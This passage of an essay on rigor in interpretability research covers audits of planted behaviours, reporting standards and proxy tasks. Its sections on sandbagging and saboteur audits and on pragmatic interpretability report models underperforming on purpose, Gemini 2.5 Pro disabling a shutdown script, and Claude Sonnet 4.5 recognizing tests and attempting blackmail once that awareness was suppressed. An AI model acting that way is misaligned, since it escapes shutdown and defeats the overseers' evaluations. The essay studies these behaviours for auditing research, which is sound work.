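When the models' explanations of themselves were truthful, asking the models worked best. When they weren't, only gradient methods helped. The best of these was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact influenced the decision. Its scores depended mostly on whether a fact was in the hidden rule. The autoencoder's features carried almost no information about that, so the auditor could use them to learn which facts the model had read, but not which it had used.

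### Planted behaviours may be easier to find

A researcher who trains a network in the ordinary way can't be sure that it learned the mechanism she intended to plant. She can force the network to learn that mechanism, but the result may differ from anything training would normally produce.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 read a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names apparently caused the mistake, which Gemma made in 26 of 30 answers with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

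The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an AI predictor whether each change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. They gave it one of three tools that had helped auditors find planted behaviours: sparse autoencoders, the autoencoders that describe activations in words, or models trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves unusual traces. A planted behaviour can activate a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor only has to look for something out of place. Gemma's mistake came from words in the prompt, and the auditor needed to know that those words had caused it. The written descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated the connection for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. The study excluded activation patching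 and steering because they come too close to running the experiment, so its negative result applies only to tools that read activations.

The team also looked back at four published cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used written descriptions of activations to explain a model's behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. One case involved a model planning a rhyme in advance, which had surprised Anthropic's researchers when they first found it. Opus may have read about that discovery in training, so its guess doesn't show that the cause was obvious all along. Still, asking someone who hasn't seen a tool's output to guess the explanation takes little effort and helps to show how much the tool contributed.

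A test's designers also decide which answer counts as correct. Llama already had quirks before Sheshadri and colleagues planted theirs, so an agent could find a real problem and get no credit for it.

### Models with nothing planted

All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions were to identify it. A test like this measures how often auditors find a planted behaviour, but not how often they would report one in a model that has none. To measure false alarms, researchers need to include models with nothing planted, for the same reason that they run an analysis on a random network. At least two teams have included such models.

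In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors at the UK AI Security Institute five models. Two were trained to sandbag, meaning to perform below their real ability on some tests. The other three were benign but could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. After up to 160 hours of combined work, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers. A probe for deception had correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the harmless habits also triggered it.

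The auditors then had up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and got two of the five right. Calling every model a sandbagger without examining any would have done as well, and would have earned a perfect score in a game without benign models. But the harmless habits were there to mislead the auditors, so false alarms may be less common in ordinary audits.

An audit at Anthropic went much better, though on an easier problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five correctly. Only one saboteur stood out in the agent's summaries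 and average scores. The auditor found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Coin tosses would get all five models right one time in 32, so the auditor probably wasn't lucky. But the evidence came from what the models wrote and did, so the result supports careful reading of transcripts and doesn't test interpretability tools.

Two benign models are also too few to measure false alarms. An auditor who wrongly accuses half of all benign models would still clear both one time in four. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5%, an auditor would have to clear 59 benign models without a mistake. Auditing that many large models would take a lot of work and compute, but it is feasible with small networks like those in InterpBench. The colleague could give the researcher 59 networks without a unit for legal language, mixed with others that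 have one, and count how often she reports finding one in the networks that lack it.

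## What papers should report, and the objections

If the researcher runs controls, registers a test and passes a blind trial, but publishes only the claim "this unit represents legal language", readers can't tell whether she tested it or only looked at twenty contracts. Several groups have therefore proposed rules for what interpretability papers should report. Other researchers think such rules would hinder research or test the wrong thing.

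### From weak claims to strong ones

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that the field relied too much on pictures and intuition and too little on hypotheses that could turn out false. One of their examples was a "sentiment neuron" that seemed to explain how a language network told positive texts from negative ones. When other researchers removed it, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. Another example was heat maps, which in one experiment made people no better at predicting a network's answers. Leavitt and Morcos advised researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

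They also showed how to strengthen a vague claim step by step, using neurons that respond selectively to one kind of thing. The right-hand column applies each step to the "legal language" unit.

| Strength | Leavitt and Morcos's example | The "legal language" unit |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | The unit is central to how the model handles law |
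| Weak | If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons | If the model represents law, some unit should fire on contracts |
| Average | Removing selective neurons lowers accuracy | Removing the unit makes the model worse at predicting text |
| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If networks rely more on directions across many neurons, removing those does more harm | Removing the unit makes the model worse on court judgments but not on rulebooks. If the model relies more on a direction across many units, removing that does more harm |

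The very weak claim can't fail, because nobody has said what "central" means. The weak claim could fail, but the twenty contracts already satisfy it. The strong claim specifies which texts the damage should affect and what the researcher would see if she had chosen the wrong part of the network.

### An audit of causal claims

In May 2026, Lin and Liu borrowed an idea from economics and examined whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. An economist who claims that a training course raised wages has to say why the people who took it would otherwise have earned about as much as those who didn't. Interpretability researchers make comparable assumptions when they claim that a circuit in GPT-2 chooses between two names. They assume that the circuit includes every pathway involved, that patching does not activate a pathway that is normally idle, and that the difference in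 logits captures the behaviour. The paper that described the circuit did not state these assumptions, and later work on misleading patches showed how such an assumption can fail.

One person coded ten well-known papers.

| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of the assumptions, in a section of its own | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A falsifiability test | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A clear distinction between these assumptions and scores such as faithfulness | 2 | 3 | 5 |

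The two papers that made the distinction were both critiques of interpretability methods.

Lin and Liu hand-picked the ten papers, so they do not claim to have measured how common the problem is. The coding also seems strict. The paper by Makelov's team got only a "partly" for falsifiability, even though the team had repeated its search on a network with random weights.

In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers, and neither recorded a section on assumptions in any of them. But the coders had only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could hardly have found such a section, and this zero adds little to the first one. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of papers, a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that offered a score in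 place of an assumption, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. They argue that the low agreement supports their case because it shows how unclear the papers are, but unclear coding instructions would also lower agreement.

The ten papers are the better evidence. They show that prominent researchers have made causal claims without fully stating what they assumed.

### What four proposals ask of an author

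Lin and Liu want anyone who makes a causal claim to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only describes an association.
2. Name the method that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
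5. Explain what would be left of the conclusion if the assumptions failed.

Hu and colleagues focus more on which conclusions each experiment can support. They ask researchers to consider how much a result depends on the way they measured it, and whether a single unit is the right thing to study. Researchers should then find out whether the network uses the information, what the part being studied does with it, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same in other networks. One study need not answer all of these questions, and answering a later question may mean revisiting an earlier one.

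Their example of parts that depend on one another comes from mice. A region on each side of the brain prepares the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement. Evidently one side could restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that falsifiable, reproducible and predictive explanations could reveal faults that ordinary tests of a model miss. They imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form when it translates "doctor" into Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". The model is biased if the neuron represents "doctor", but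 not necessarily if it represents "male", and only sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors can show which it is.

Lee's team also rated four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and concluded that none met all three standards. These ratings apply to whole families, so a particular claim based on an autoencoder could still meet all three.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two papers that gave conflicting explanations of the networks that combine shuffles. Both had passed peer review, and it took a third paper to show that each was partly right. Lan's team therefore want review to continue after publication, on a shared site where people can attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a particular claim. Authors would supply the model version, code, prompts and random seeds so that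 others could rerun the work.

In an imaginary audit of a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks, the auditors reproduce the main results but notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several supposedly important parts of the model have no effect or the opposite effect, and the study's main claim no longer holds.

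The site Lan's team propose has no users yet, and it might not have resolved the conflict they start from. Reviewers could have noticed that the interventions offered as evidence for the coset explanation were weak tests, but reconciling the two papers required discovering structure that both had missed.

### The "legal language" claim, rewritten

Suppose the researcher's registered test on judgments and rulebooks succeeded, and she then tested whether the model uses the unit. The table shows, with invented results, what she might report to satisfy all four proposals.

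| Part of the report | What she writes | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In this model, the unit responds to legal subject matter, and later layers use it to predict legal terms. The part about later layers is causal and rests on activation patching | Lin and Liu |
| Search | She looked through 10,000 units and rejected three labels before choosing this one | Lan and colleagues |
| Prediction | The unit had to fire on at least 400 of 500 judgments and at most 25 of 500 rulebooks. It fired on 431 and 12. "Numbered clauses" implied the opposite | Lee and colleagues |
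| Use | Patching in the unit's activation from a news report raised the loss on legal terms in judgments by 6%, and hardly changed the loss on rulebooks. Patching 50 other units that fire equally often raised the loss on legal terms by 0.5% on average | Hu and colleagues |
| Assumption | Patching does not activate another pathway. Activations from recipes and sports reports gave similar results. If the assumption is false, only the claim about what the unit responds to survives | Lin and Liu |
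| Open questions | The unit may only pass on a signal from an earlier layer, and a direction across several units might work better | Hu and colleagues |
| Checks | The unit sorted 92% of the texts correctly, compared with 70% for the best unit in 99 random networks. A colleague got similar results on new texts. The code and texts are public | Lan and colleagues, Lee and colleagues |
| Failures | The unit missed 69 judgments, mostly about tax. She tested only English | Lan and colleagues |

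She gives both percentages, which also follows the dead salmon paper's advice to report how large a difference is as well as whether it is significant.

The report fits on about a page, and readers can use it to argue with her. Someone might point out that judgments are written more formally than rulebooks, so "formal writing" would have passed her test too. Readers who had only the original sentence could not have raised this objection.

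### Whether rules would stifle exploration

Producing that page takes several experiments, and a researcher can't do this for each of thousands of units. Some people therefore worry that strict rules would discourage exploration in a young field. Orgad, Barez and colleagues report in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a similar point by imagining Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them.

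These are good arguments for letting researchers study what they like, and the proposed rules would still allow that, because they govern what researchers may claim afterward. Lin and Liu's rules apply only to causal claims. Lan and colleagues agree that exploration should be the norm while nobody is sure what good practice is. They want a small set of rules that researchers can revise, and argue that starting early will show where people disagree.

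The rules would place some burden on researchers. Lin and Liu count "circuit" as a causal word, so someone who has found an interesting set of parts would have to list her assumptions or call it a "candidate circuit". A more serious danger is that authors will paste in a standard list of assumptions without thinking about it. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should be told to look for this. Psychology's experience with preregistration suggests that the rules' success would depend heavily on whether reviewers actually check.

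### Registration when experiments take minutes

A drug trial takes years, so writing the plan first adds relatively little time. An interpretability experiment may take less time than writing its plan, and if the result is wrong, other people can rerun the experiment.

But fast experiments also make registration more useful, because a researcher could try 20 false explanations in an afternoon and find one that passes by luck. She only has to register the test she intends to cite as evidence, not all 20.

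The objection is right about rerunning. Once a researcher has published a definite claim, anyone who tests it on new texts is testing a prediction, even if she never registered it. But someone has to run those tests, and Lan and colleagues point out that checking other people's results brings little prestige and that the findings often end up buried in chat servers and forum threads. Outsiders also can't examine the internals of a model whose developer keeps the weights private, so registration matters most for claims about such models.

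### Whether a useful explanation needs to be true

On the pragmatic view, an explanation that helps people fix or monitor a model needs no further justification. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had moved toward this view over the previous year, partly because attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks had made disappointing progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommend judging research by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a larger safety goal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes as a simple, boring technique that works.

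The team's history is a good argument for proxy tasks. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress largely by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations. They say this taught them little about whether autoencoders were useful. They learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built from autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. The classifiers mostly did not, and the team cut back this research.

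Simple methods were sometimes enough. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

In 2026, Orgad and colleagues similarly argued that authors should name a decision their findings would change, show that the change helps, and compare it with ordinary alternatives such as prompting or further training.

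These standards are demanding. Google DeepMind also accepts falsifiable predictions as proxy tasks and lets researchers choose the task after they finish exploring. That seems reasonable because the task is a new experiment that can fail, but researchers should report how many tasks they tried.

However, people sometimes need the explanation to be true. In 2025 Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's alignment tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind presents this as a success for the pragmatic approach. But if the subtraction failed to remove the model's belief that it was being tested, or disturbed the model in some other way, the 8% doesn't show how the model behaves without that belief. Google DeepMind calls this "a core difficulty".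 It also reports that some other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but, unlike the successful one, did not lead it to attempt blackmail. The usefulness of the 8% therefore depends on an explanation that still needs testing.

A monitor may need less explanation. Suppose a company uses the "legal language" unit to flag documents for a lawyer. If the unit catches 95% of the legal documents in a fresh random sample, the company can rely on it for similar documents without knowing what the unit represents. But if customers start sending contracts without numbered clauses, the company will need to know whether the unit tracks the subject or the numbering.

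*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong post, criticizes Google DeepMind for not explaining how researchers would notice that a proxy task no longer tracks the real goal. Google DeepMind does warn of this danger and recommends testing on different data. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly state their intention to lie. A tested explanation would also help researchers see which changes in the data are likely to matter.

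### Models that may have no short explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the search for mechanistic explanations may be misguided. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that someone could keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They cite a 2023 study in which researchers took months to find a group of parts involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

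The argument from size is persuasive for whole models but much weaker for single behaviours, because a large model could contain millions of mechanisms, some simple enough to describe in a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. But the claim that such a pattern represents honesty, for example, needs the same tests as the claim that a unit represents law.

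Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and they make falsifiability part of their definition of the field. But they say the field can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true.

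Researchers can adopt reporting rules before they settle this. If a behaviour has no short explanation, any short explanation proposed for it will fail on some inputs, and a report that lists failures will show where. The unit that missed 69 judgments may be an example.

When Google DeepMind announced its change of direction, a commenter who had criticized the field for years called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Such remarks are usually suspect when made after the fact, but this commenter could link to published criticisms showing earlier scepticism. Those criticisms would be stronger evidence of foresight if they had said what result to expect and by when.

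### Which rules apply to exploratory work

Researchers can explore freely and still be strict about what they present as established. The table suggests how to divide the rules.

| Rule | Exploratory finding | Claim offered as established |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of the two it is | Yes | Yes |
| Report how many parts and labels the researcher tried | Yes | Yes |
| Show randomly chosen examples as well as the best ones | Yes | Yes |
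| Share the code, texts and model version where possible | Yes | Yes |
| Run the analysis on a control network | If it takes little work | Yes |
| Name a rival explanation and test both on new data | No | Yes |
| Register that test | No | Yes, especially if outsiders can't rerun it |
| State and test causal assumptions | No, if the paper calls the cause a guess | Yes, if the claim is causal |
| Compare with simpler methods | No | Yes, if the paper claims the explanation is useful |

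If a company uses an exploratory label from a paper in an audit that helps decide whether to release a model, it is treating the label as established, even if no one has done new research on it. The company should then run the tests that the paper's author was entitled to skip.
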